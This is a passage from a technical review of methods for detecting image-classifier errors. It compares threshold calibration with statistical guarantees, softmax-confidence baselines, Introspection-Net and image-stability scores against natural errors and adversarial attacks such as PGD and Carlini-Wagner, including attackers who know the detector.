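PASA's actual false alarm rate also depends on how it combines its two scores, and the paper gives two incompatible rules. In the description of the method, PASA rejects an image if either score fails its threshold. If each score has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate could then reach 10%, unless the thresholds are set so that the two rates total 5%. In the description of the experiments, PASA accepts an image if either score passes, which would keep the combined rate at or below 5%.

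A modest shift in the scores can substantially change the error rate at a fixed threshold. In the worked example, if new conditions raise the scores of correct predictions by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 1.645 rises from 5% to 13%.

A threshold can become much less reliable when the kind of image changes. Wan and Yang used 50,000 ImageNet photographs to set thresholds for a 0.5% false alarm rate, then tested the detectors on satellite images. GeoLID, a rival to VoteAlign, flagged 56.95% of the clean satellite images. Resetting its threshold with 3,000 satellite images reduced this to 0.2%, but also reduced the share of attacks it detected from 84% to 29%. Much of the earlier detection rate had come from a threshold that was too low for satellite images. VoteAlign raised no false alarms on the 2,000 satellite test images with either threshold, so the effect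 depends heavily on the detector.

### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

Dang and colleagues investigated how much an operator loses by not knowing what kind of error to expect. They tested four detectors on two networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, giving 24 combinations. They tested each combination against nine threats: three sets of images from unfamiliar classes, three distortions (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool). The detector always had to reject wrong predictions and accept right ones.

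For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets. The first contained only ordinary images. The rest added examples of the threat being tested, the other eight threats, or all nine.

They first chose the threshold that maximized F1, a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 runs, this made the detector reject every test image, because some tuning sets had far more of one class than the other. They then tried two remedies, balancing the classes before computing F1 and maximizing the g-mean instead. The g-mean is the square root of the product of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct predictions accepted, so it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Using both remedies gave 1,728 results.

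Thresholds worked best when tuned on ordinary images plus examples of the threat the detector would face. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning set made the thresholds worse, and once those were included, examples of the threat it would face no longer made a significant difference. When that threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary images alone and maximizing the g-mean worked best. Dang and colleagues suggest that mixing unrelated threats spreads out the scores of both right and wrong predictions, so the threshold doesn't work well for any of the threats.

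The ordinary images included the classifier's natural errors, so the advice amounts to tuning on natural errors and using the same threshold against everything else. This is encouraging for a shared detector, but the statistical tests combine all nine threats, only three of which are attacks, so they don't show how well the advice works for adversarial errors alone.

Maximizing the g-mean also beat the usual 5% false alarm rule on F1, g-mean and the share of errors caught. The 5% rule gave fewer false alarms, and a larger share of its alarms were correct. In the worked example, tuning on natural errors for the highest g-mean puts the threshold at 0.7, where the detector catches 76% of natural errors and 98% of adversarial ones but rejects 24% of correct predictions. This is an improvement only if the operator can tolerate rejecting that many correct predictions.

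### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

If an operator sets the threshold so that exactly 5% of the validation scores exceed it, the actual false alarm rate will be above 5% about half the time. Several recent papers use methods that account for this.

The simplest method is conformal calibration, which *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) applies to detectors of unusual data. It ranks a new score among the scores of normal calibration inputs and raises an alarm if the new score is in the top 5%. If the new input is also normal and comes from the same source, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. A poor detector has the same limit on false alarms but misses more unusual inputs. However, the limit applies to the average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold with a higher false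 alarm rate.

Wan and Yang use a stricter method, the Neyman–Pearson rule, which limits the chance of such bad luck. They sort $n$ calibration scores from low to high and use the $k$-th as the threshold, where

$$k = \min\left\{ r : \sum_{i=r}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-\alpha)^i \alpha^{n-i} \le \delta \right\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false alarm rate and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The sum is the probability that at least $r$ of the $n$ scores lie below the ideal threshold, which would make the $r$-th score too low. With 50,000 images, $\alpha$ = 0.1% and $\delta$ = 5%, the rule sets the threshold so that about 38 calibration scores exceed it, rather than the 50 expected at a 0.1% rate. For the same $\alpha$ and $\delta$, the rule needs at least 2,995 images to produce a threshold.

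VoteAlign also requires a support vector machine to confirm each alarm. This second check can only cancel alarms, so the guarantee still holds. It removed 62% of the false alarms, which helps explain why the measured rate of 0.027% was so far below the target. The false alarm rate varied less between draws when the calibration set was larger. It ranged from 0.007% to 0.036% across draws of 3,000 images, and from 0.024% to 0.031% across draws of 20,000.

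The same reasoning can limit the miss rate if the calibration scores come from errors. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) aims to control missed fires and describes both the Neyman–Pearson rule and conformal risk control, which limits the average false negative rate. The Neyman–Pearson rule needs at least 59 errors to limit the miss rate to 5% with 95% confidence. With 475 natural errors, it would allow 16 misses instead of 23, which would raise the false alarm rate in the worked example from 60% to about 67%.

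An operator may want guarantees on both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a method for predicting when robots will fail at a task. The method tests each candidate threshold against a limit on each rate, and returns no threshold if none passes both tests. With both limits at 5%, it should return no threshold for the worked example, because none keeps both rates below 24% for natural errors or below 8% for adversarial ones.

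Some guarantees instead limit the share of errors among accepted predictions. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated picking a threshold that meets a 5% limit on 200 calibration points. On new data, the error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. With a threshold based on an exact binomial bound, the error rate never exceeded the limit, but the detector accepted less than 1% of inputs. A classifier can also meet this kind of limit without any detector, for example if it gets 4% of its inputs wrong and the limit is 5%.

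### Which guarantees survive an attacker

The guarantee on false alarms still holds during an attack, because it covers only clean inputs that the classifier gets right, and an attacker's images don't change those inputs' scores. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that, when inputs arrive in batches, a version of this guarantee holds for each genuine input whatever the attacker puts in the rest of the batch. The proof assumes that the batch can't affect the scoring method or the calibration data used on it. An operator who keeps updating the threshold from live traffic could therefore lose the guarantee if attacked images got into the calibration data. The guarantee also doesn't cover perturbed images that the classifier still gets right, which an error detector should accept.

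A guarantee on the miss rate holds only for errors like those in the calibration set, and an attacker can produce different ones. Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew how it worked, and its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.69. In the worked example, the same fall corresponds to a drop in the mean score of adversarial errors from 2.8 to about 0.7. At the threshold of 1.645, the false alarm rate is still 5%, but the detector now catches 17% of adversarial errors instead of 88%. At the threshold of 1.155, chosen to miss 5% of adversarial errors, it now misses 68%.

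An attack can break such a guarantee even if it doesn't target the detector. Zhou and Wang tested thresholds for a detector of AI-generated images on image generators that were missing from the calibration data. With a 20% limit on accepted errors, the exact binomial method never exceeded the limit when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, but always did when it included all three. A new attack could have the same effect as a hard generator.

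Most work on guarantees that hold under attack concerns prediction sets, where the classifier outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one with a probability of, say, 95%. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) shows that if the calibration data are clean, an attack can push the actual probability arbitrarily far below 95%. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) restore the guarantee for every perturbation up to a fixed size by calculating how far any such perturbation could move a label's score and allowing for the worst case. This tends to make the sets larger, and *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes other work that tries to shrink them.

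A prediction set can serve as an error detector if the operator accepts a prediction only when it is the sole label in the set. The detector then accepts an error only if the right label is missing from the set, which is guaranteed to happen for at most 5% of inputs. Ten-step PGD fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Pang and colleagues 99.78% of the time, so the guarantee would limit the miss rate on attacked images to just over 5%. The same network gets 4.64% of clean images wrong, so a detector could accept every one of these natural errors and still stay within the 5% limit. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, and it no longer holds if the attacker exceeds the fixed perturbation size or picks out the images that are easiest to attack.

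## Detectors that read the network's outputs

The detection score that takes the least computation is 1 minus the maximum softmax probability, which the classifier has already computed. A higher score means a more suspect input. The method needs no training, no examples of errors and no access to the hidden layers. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a simple baseline for later detectors to beat. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still call it the canonical baseline for predicting a classifier's failures.

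### Why low confidence finds natural errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. On unaltered test images, the AUROC was 0.97 for MNIST, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. On text, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 for judging whether film reviews were positive to 0.96 for labelling parts of speech in news articles.

Reading the network's outputs can reveal natural errors because many of them happen on images that contain evidence for more than one class. A sloppy 3 that resembles an 8 raises the logits of both digits, so the gap between them is small and the softmax function splits the probability. Training encourages this split because the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right class, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 but 4.6 for 0.01. On images that could belong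 to either of two classes, a network gets a lower average loss by dividing the probability than by putting nearly all of it on one class.

The confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks predictions. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) simulates two models that make identical predictions. The first model's confidence equals its chance of being right, which varies from 0 to 1. The second rescales the same values to the range from 0.9 to 1, so it is badly overconfident. Both get an AUROC of 0.82, because a threshold of 0.95 on the second model's confidence rejects exactly the same predictions as a threshold of 0.5 on the first's. A network can therefore be 80% confident on average in its CIFAR-10 errors and still have an AUROC of 0.93.

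### How hard the baseline is to beat

Two benchmarks from 2022 compared softmax confidence with more elaborate methods, and both found that none of these consistently beat it. The broader one, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022), compared methods from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other's. It used six image datasets, which included wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The alternatives to softmax confidence included the largest logit, networks trained to estimate confidence, and the Mahalanobis distance of hidden activations. The main measure was AURC, which averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all thresholds, so lower is better.

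Softmax confidence wasn't always best, but Jaeger and colleagues found no rival that was reliably better across datasets and kinds of failure. ConfidNet, for example, uses an extra network to estimate the true confidence, like the one Pang and colleagues trained. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, its AURC (multiplied by 1,000) was 5.32, slightly better than the 5.62 for softmax, but on the wildlife photographs it was worse, at 143 against 62. Jaeger and colleagues also count as a softmax baseline a second method, which averages the probabilities over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. It was often better than plain softmax.

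Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores on six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. Softmax confidence again performed competitively, even against methods that require training several networks, but it was still far from good enough for clinical use. On every dataset at least one score reached an AUROC above 0.75, but at a false alarm rate of 20%, the scores still missed a very large share of errors on most datasets.

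Neither benchmark included adversarial inputs. Jaeger and colleagues studied failures on ordinary test images, images with corruptions such as blur, unfamiliar varieties of a known class (a breed of dog missing from the training data, for instance) and entirely new classes. Bernhardt and colleagues studied only errors on the kind of images the classifier was built for. The well-known result that softmax is hard to beat was therefore shown only for natural errors and unfamiliar images, and it gives no reason to trust softmax confidence under attack.

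*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, 2024) found that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. For example, if one of ten predictions is wrong, AURC is 0.29 when the wrong one has the highest confidence and 0.19 when it has the second highest. The paper's proposed replacement, which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs rather than of accepted inputs, falls only from 0.10 to 0.09. Switching to it substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. The order of the methods in the 2022 benchmark is therefore doubtful, but Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC, which doesn't have this flaw, and came to much the same conclusion about softmax.

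The other qualification is that some networks' softmax confidence is poor at detecting errors to begin with. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tests more than 20 adjustable scores, all computed from the logits, on 84 ImageNet classifiers. Once the scores were tuned, classifiers of similar accuracy ranked their errors about equally well, including some that had been very poor at it. The problem was related to underconfidence, and the logits of those networks evidently already contained the information needed. If a network has an unusually low AUROC, this kind of adjustment is worth trying before building anything larger.

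Recent results haven't displaced the softmax baseline on clean images. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured an average AUROC of 0.920 for natural errors on 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks. Shin and Kim improved on softmax by adding a signal from the hidden activations, and their combination did at least as well as softmax alone in 379 of 385 comparisons on shifted data. But the gain shrinks as the baseline gets better. For two versions of the same transformer, it was 0.42 percentage points on the one with the weaker softmax baseline and 0.08 on the other.

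### Where confidence fails

With only two classes, softmax confidence depends on a single number, the gap $g$ between the two logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

The table shows four inputs and a detector that rejects any prediction with a confidence below 0.9.

| Input | Logit gap | Confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 6 | 0.9975 | Accepts |
| Natural error | 1 | 0.73 | Rejects |
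| Error from a smallest-change attack | 0.1 | 0.52 | Rejects |
| Error from a confident attack | 12 | 0.99999 | Accepts |

The detector catches both the natural error and the smallest-change attack because both inputs lie close to the border between the classes. It misses the confident attack, and any confidence threshold high enough to reject that attack's confidence of 0.99999 would also reject the correct prediction.

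Real networks behave much like this. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, a companion paper to their baseline, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note that softmax confidence easily detects attacks that stop when the wrong class reaches about 50%, because clean images usually get more than that. Attacks that keep going tend to produce higher confidence than clean images do. Kalita and Singh ran PGD on their 14 networks, with changes of up to 2, 4 and 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. The AUROC of softmax confidence for telling attacked images from clean ones was 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023, respectively. Softmax confidence was no better at detecting errors. On a mixture of clean images and images attacked at the weakest setting, it separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.32.

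If the detector rejected high-confidence inputs instead of low-confidence ones, its AUROC against the strongest of these attacks would be 0.977, but its AUROC on natural errors would fall from 0.920 to 0.080. This is much like the earlier hypothetical detector, whose single weight on confidence could suit only one kind of error.

A detector that rejects confidence that is either too low or too high catches some of the attacks that a lower limit alone misses, but not all of them. Suppose the gaps of correct predictions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The lower confidence limit of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.2 and rejects about 3% of correct predictions. An upper limit at a gap of 10 rejects another 2%, the most confident ones, and catches the attack that ends at a gap of 12. But an attack that ends at a gap of 8 passes both limits, and an upper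 limit low enough to catch it would reject 16% of correct predictions. An attack that ends at a gap of 6 has the same gap as a typical correct prediction, so no rule based on the gap alone can separate them.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, built a detector that flags an input when the logit of its predicted class exceeds an upper limit. They used the logit because softmax confidence is too close to 1 for an upper limit to be useful. In their example, a network labels a photograph of an arctic fox correctly with 99% confidence. It labels three attacked versions "radio", all with a confidence of 1 but very different logits. For each class, they took the logits of correctly classified training images and set the limit at the upper quartile plus a multiple of the interquartile range. With a multiple of 3, the detector falsely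 flagged 0.07% of genuine CIFAR-10 images and at most 0.07% of ImageNet images on three networks. With a multiple of 1.5, it falsely flagged 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and between 0.7% and 1.2% on ImageNet.

An upper limit on the logit need not reject many genuine images if it only has to catch attacks that push the logit above almost any value a genuine image produces. An attacker can evade this limit by aiming for a more ordinary value. The limit also misses natural errors with small logits, so the detector would also need a lower limit.

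Attackers can also deliberately match the softmax probabilities of clean images. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this on CIFAR-10, the average length of the change to the image rose from 0.43 to between 1.08 and 2.82, depending on how closely the probabilities had to match, and the success rate fell from 100% to between 63% and 83%. They took this as a sign that even a detector that attackers can bypass forces them to make more visible changes. This is limited reassurance, because ordinary PGD defeats the softmax detector without being adapted to it.

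### What the softmax function discards

A detector that reads all the logits has more information than one that reads only the maximum softmax probability.

The softmax function removes the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 8 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 16 and 10. The probabilities in principle preserve all other information about the logits, since the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

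In practice, at the 32-bit precision standard for neural networks, a two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the two logits exceeds about 17, and the detector can no longer rank predictions above that point. Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding affected 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. It also made natural errors harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.86 at 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit. They recommend computing the softmax function at 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a constant first. In any study that compares logits with softmax confidence at lower precision, part of the difference may come from rounding.

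Taking the maximum loses the most information, because it reduces ten probabilities on CIFAR-10, or a thousand on ImageNet, to one. Shin and Kim point out that, near any given input to a network with 768 features in its last hidden layer, small changes to those features in 767 independent directions leave the maximum softmax probability essentially unchanged. They acknowledge that most of those directions may be unrelated to errors, but a detector that reads only the maximum probability cannot use the ones that are related.

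However, restoring the level of the logits can make natural errors harder to detect. Two simple scores keep the level: the largest logit and the energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Kalita and Singh compared them with softmax confidence on natural errors, using pretrained networks whose last layer they had retrained on four datasets. The average AUROC was 0.876 for softmax confidence, 0.804 for the largest logit and 0.784 for energy. Kalita and Singh attribute the weakness of energy to the retrained layers, which left the scale of the logits uncalibrated. Jaeger and colleagues also found the largest logit worse than softmax confidence on ordinary test images, with an AURC of 88 against 70 on CIFAR-100. The softmax function seems to help detect natural errors by removing the level, which is mostly a nuisance for this task.

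The level of the logits also doesn't settle how to handle attacks, because attacks can raise or lower it. The attacks of Ozbulak and colleagues drove the largest logit far above its normal range. In the PGD test on CIFAR-10, energy did as badly as softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.022 at the strongest setting. But Aigrain and Detyniecki found lower logits under attack in an MNIST classifier, where the largest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits, 10.8 for BIM errors, 8.8 for FGSM errors and 3.4 for DeepFool errors. They suggest that an attack can raise the probability of a wrong class more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising that class's logit. Differences in datasets and attack settings probably explain the disagreement. A fixed rule such as "reject high logits" would work in one of these studies and fail in another, so the natural next step is to learn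 the rule from examples.

### Introspection-Net

In 2019, Aigrain and Detyniecki introduced Introspection-Net, a small neural network that takes a classifier's logits as input and outputs a confidence value. It is trained to output 1 when the classifier's prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong, without changing the classifier. The network has three fully connected layers of 128 neurons. Training randomly switches off 20% of the outputs of each of the first two layers, which discourages the network from memorising its examples.

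With several layers, the detector can learn a rule that a single confidence threshold can't express. For example, it can reject predictions whose two largest logits are nearly equal, as well as those with a large gap between the two but an unusual overall logit level.

The training set combined 5,000 ordinary images with 700 examples of each of eight other kinds:

- images with a black patch added, which the classifier then got wrong
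- errors caused by FGSM, BIM and DeepFool
- two kinds of random noise
- images from two unrelated datasets

The researchers held back a tenth of this data for validation and tested the detector on 2,000 images of each kind. They ran the experiment once with an MNIST classifier and once with a CIFAR-10 classifier, a wide residual network.

The patched images are the only stand-in for natural errors. Aigrain and Detyniecki used them because good classifiers make few mistakes on MNIST. Theirs was 99.65% accurate, which leaves about 35 errors in a test set of 10,000. They covered a square of 7 by 7 pixels in each test image and kept the images that the classifier got wrong. Nobody chose the patch to fool this particular classifier, so it isn't an adversarial perturbation, but these aren't errors on untouched images either. Patched images made up only an eighth of the error examples in training,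 while attacks made up three eighths and noise and unrelated images made up half.

### Introspection-Net on CIFAR-10

The table compares Introspection-Net with the maximum softmax probability. Miss rates are for a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions.

| Kind of error | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, Introspection-Net | Miss rate, softmax | Miss rate, Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
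| Patched images | 0.676 | 0.698 | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| BIM | 0.144 | 0.979 | 99.9% | 7.3% |
| FGSM | 0.895 | 0.944 | 71.5% | 55.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.950 | 0.890 | 50.8% | 71.6% |

Aigrain and Detyniecki treat correct predictions as the positive class, so the false positive rates they report are miss rates. They took the measure from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which also treats the inputs a detector should accept as positive. The threshold depends only on correct predictions, so one threshold can produce all four miss rates. This makes Introspection-Net a fully shared detector.

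Introspection-Net improves most on softmax confidence against BIM, where it caught about 93% of the errors and softmax confidence accepted almost every one. Trust Score, a rival method that compares an input's distances to training examples of different classes, got an AUROC of only 0.561 on the same attack. But BIM accounts for all of Introspection-Net's average improvement over softmax confidence. Over the other three rows, the miss rate averages 67% for softmax confidence and 68% for Introspection-Net, because the gain on FGSM and the small gain on patched images roughly cancel the loss on DeepFool.

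That loss is the most informative result in the table. The classifier's average confidence was only 54.0% on DeepFool errors, against 94.8% on correct predictions, so a plain confidence threshold does well. Introspection-Net could in principle do at least as well, since the logits it reads determine the softmax probabilities, but the weights it learned from the mixed training set didn't make full use of that information. The reason may be that one set of weights had to cover eight kinds of error, or just that the training set was small. Training the same network on DeepFool errors alone would have distinguished the two explanations, but Aigrain and Detyniecki didn't try it.

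The MNIST results suggest that the size of the trade-off can vary. The AUROC rose from 0.760 to 0.958 on BIM and from 0.856 to 0.979 on FGSM, and stayed at 0.98 on DeepFool. The miss rate for DeepFool errors rose from zero to 2.9%, a much smaller increase than on CIFAR-10. For patched images, the AUROC rose from 0.863 to 0.878, but the miss rate stayed at about 35%.

There is little sign of an improvement on natural errors in CIFAR-10 either. With 2,000 test images, each miss rate has a standard error of almost one percentage point, so a gap of 2.8 points is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. The patched images are also an odd test, because their errors are evidently much harder to recognise from confidence than ordinary ones. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.676 on them, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel got 0.93 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with a similar network. A small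 gain on patched images is therefore almost no evidence of whether Introspection-Net would match the baseline on the natural errors that the baseline handles best.

It is also unclear how much of the success against BIM comes from the logits themselves, because Aigrain and Detyniecki compare a network trained on examples of every attack in the test with a softmax threshold that wasn't trained on any. They show that the largest and smallest logits separate correct predictions from errors visibly better than the largest and smallest probabilities do, which supports their explanation. But they didn't train the same network on all the softmax probabilities, or on the logarithms of those probabilities, which keep every difference between logits and lose only their overall level.

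The researchers consider the need for examples of each kind of error one of the method's main drawbacks, and they propose learning from the logits of ordinary images alone as future work. All three attacks in the test were also in the training set, so the 7.3% miss rate on BIM may not hold for an attack that changes the logits differently.

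## Detectors that test whether a prediction is stable

Introspection-Net has to learn from examples of each kind of error. A detector can avoid this by making a harmless change to the image, running the classifier again and comparing the two outputs. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the output should hardly change. Bahat and colleagues observed that it usually changes little when the prediction is right but often changes a lot when the prediction is wrong, whether or not someone tampered with the image. Feature squeezing relies on the same idea, and GraN smooths the image before measuring gradients.

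### The KL divergence score

The simplest detector of Bahat and colleagues runs the classifier once more, usually on a mirrored copy of the image. If $F(x)$ is the set of softmax probabilities for the image $x$ and $t(x)$ is the copy, the score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two outputs:

$$D_{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(t(x))\big) = \sum_c F_c(x)\,\ln\frac{F_c(x)}{F_c(t(x))}$$

The score is zero if the two outputs are identical. It is large if a class has a high probability in the original output but a low probability in the copy's output. The threshold is the only number an operator has to set.

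Suppose a network with three classes predicts "cat" for each of these images:

| Prediction | Cat, dog, fox (original) | Cat, dog, fox (mirrored) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Natural error | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.085 |
| Adversarial error | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 2.18 |

For the natural error, the three terms are 0.60 ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.243, 0.35 ln(0.35/0.55) = −0.158 and zero, for a total of 0.085. A threshold of 0.05 catches both errors, but 0.1 catches only the adversarial one. A detector based on softmax confidence would flag the natural error but rank the adversarial error as the safest of the three predictions.

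The score measures how much the two outputs differ, not whether they are correct. If the network misclassified a fox as a cat with a probability of 0.90 on the original and 0.88 on the copy, the score could be as low as for a correct prediction.

Bahat and colleagues argue that this test is still useful for classifiers trained on mirrored images, as many are, because such training rewards the right class on each copy separately and doesn't force the two outputs to match. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks, only one of which had trained on mirrored images, and found no meaningful difference in how well the detector rejected errors. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, found that such training made the mirrored copy somewhat less useful for natural errors. Including the copy in their confidence estimate improved it by 0.25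 points on a 100-point scale for a network trained on mirrored images, and by 1.39 points for one that wasn't.

### Results for the two kinds of error

Bahat and colleagues tested the score against the Carlini-Wagner attack. When the attack could produce any wrong class, the mirrored copy gave an AUROC of 0.936 and 0.976 on two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.966 on an ImageNet network. Zooming in by 5% worked about as well, and changing the brightness worked slightly less well. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class on ImageNet, the AUROC was close to 1. It remained close to 1 when they raised the attack's confidence setting from 0 to 8, a change that made softmax confidence a much worse detector.

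Natural errors were much harder to detect. The table gives each detector's AUROC on ordinarily trained networks, and includes a learned detector that the researchers built for natural errors. STL-10 is a ten-class set of photographs with larger images than CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | KL divergence score | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
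| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |

The KL score beats softmax confidence by only 0.001 to 0.010, and on adversarially trained networks it falls behind.

On ImageNet, the only dataset with results for both kinds of error, the KL score detects adversarial errors better than natural ones. If a prediction counts as right when the correct class is among the network's top five, the score's AUROC is 0.966 for adversarial errors and 0.823 for natural ones. If the scores followed the equal-spread normal distributions in the earlier worked example, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would catch about 83% of the adversarial errors and 37% of the natural ones. Real scores may not follow those distributions.

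### Why stability adds little for natural errors

Kalita and Singh offer an explanation based on the margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits. They prove that a change to the image can alter the predicted label only if

$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the logits. If mirroring an image gives $\lVert\Delta\rVert = 1$, for example, a prediction with a margin above 1.41 must survive.

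Many natural errors have small margins, so their labels change easily, but softmax confidence already captures most of this effect. Testing stability adds information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and found almost no such difference. Within the groups, the size of the movement separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.515.

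Their own stability score combines how often the label stays the same with how much the confidence shifts under six mild image changes, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. On 14 CIFAR-10 networks, its AUROC for natural errors was 0.904, against 0.920 for softmax confidence. A version based on KL divergence didn't beat softmax confidence on these networks either, so the small advantage that Bahat and colleagues found may not carry over to other networks.

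Attacks, by contrast, can give a wrong prediction a large margin that depends on a fragile pattern in the pixels. A blur may partly remove that pattern and so move the logits much further than expected for such a large margin. In the PGD tests where softmax confidence did far worse than chance, Kalita and Singh's stability score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83 at the weakest setting, 0.80 at the middle one and 0.73 at the strongest.

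On a mixture of clean and weakly attacked images, it separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for softmax confidence. This is good evidence for a shared detector, since the same formula lost only 0.016 on natural errors alone. However, adversarial errors outnumber natural ones in such a mixture, so the 0.87 is a poor measure of how many natural errors a single threshold for both would catch.

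### The learned detector and what it risks

The learned detector of Bahat and colleagues runs the classifier on the original image and five altered copies: one mirrored, one with different brightness, one with different contrast, one without colour and one with a slight horizontal blur. The detector ranks the classes by their logits on the original image and keeps the top few (20 for ImageNet). It then passes the logits of those classes from all six versions (120 numbers for ImageNet) to a small neural network that estimates the probability of an error.

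This network trains on labelled images that the classifier didn't train on, because a classifier makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data. For ImageNet, the researchers trained it on a fifth of the validation images and tested it on the rest.

The learned detector improves on softmax confidence by 0.030 to 0.040 on the three datasets. Part of the gain may not come from measuring stability, since the network also receives the logits of the unaltered image, as Introspection-Net does. Bahat and colleagues don't report a version trained on those logits alone, which would have shown how much the altered copies contribute.

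Bahat and colleagues use the learned detector only for natural errors because an attacker could exploit its many weights. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten adversarial detectors, and those that relied on a second neural network did worst. There is little reason to think a second network will stop an attacker who can fool the first. But Bahat and colleagues didn't attack the learned detector, so we can't tell from their results how much less resistant to attack it is in exchange for its extra accuracy.

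An operator could run both in sequence, using the KL score to screen out attacks and the learned detector to check whatever remains. Bahat and colleagues warn that an attacker could then fool the learned detector into rejecting images that the classifier gets right. The learned detector can't readmit an attack that the KL score has rejected, so the added risk is false alarms.

### When the attacker knows the detector

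The results so far assume an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. An attacker who knows both can search for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector scores below its threshold. Bahat and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with attacks aimed at a particular wrong class. They set each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate and measured the average size of the change to the image on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

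| Attacker knows the detector? | Altered copy | Temperature | Attacks that passed | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Mirrored | Standard | 2% | 0.75 |
| Yes | Mirrored | Standard | 100% | 1.64 |
| Yes | Zoomed | Standard | 97% | 1.71 |
| Yes | Shifted | Standard | 93% | 1.20 |
| Yes | Mirrored | Low | 53% | 7.54 |
| Yes | Zoomed | Low | 55% | 6.84 |
| Yes | Shifted | Low | 84% | 4.17 |

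The temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. The standard value is 1, and the low values were between 0.12 and 0.16. A low temperature makes the score depend mainly on the few highest-ranked classes, which are harder for the attacker to keep stable.

At the standard temperature, the detector gave almost no protection against an informed attacker. With a low temperature and a mirrored copy, it stopped nearly half the attacks, and those that got past it needed changes ten times as large as before, which people could easily see. But Bahat and colleagues don't report how well the detector catches natural errors at the low temperature, the setting that best resists attacks.

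The protection was also weaker when the attacker would accept any wrong class. The average change was then only 1.4, which people wouldn't easily notice. The researchers consider such attacks less interesting on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar, such as breeds of dog, but they may still matter to an operator who needs the right label.

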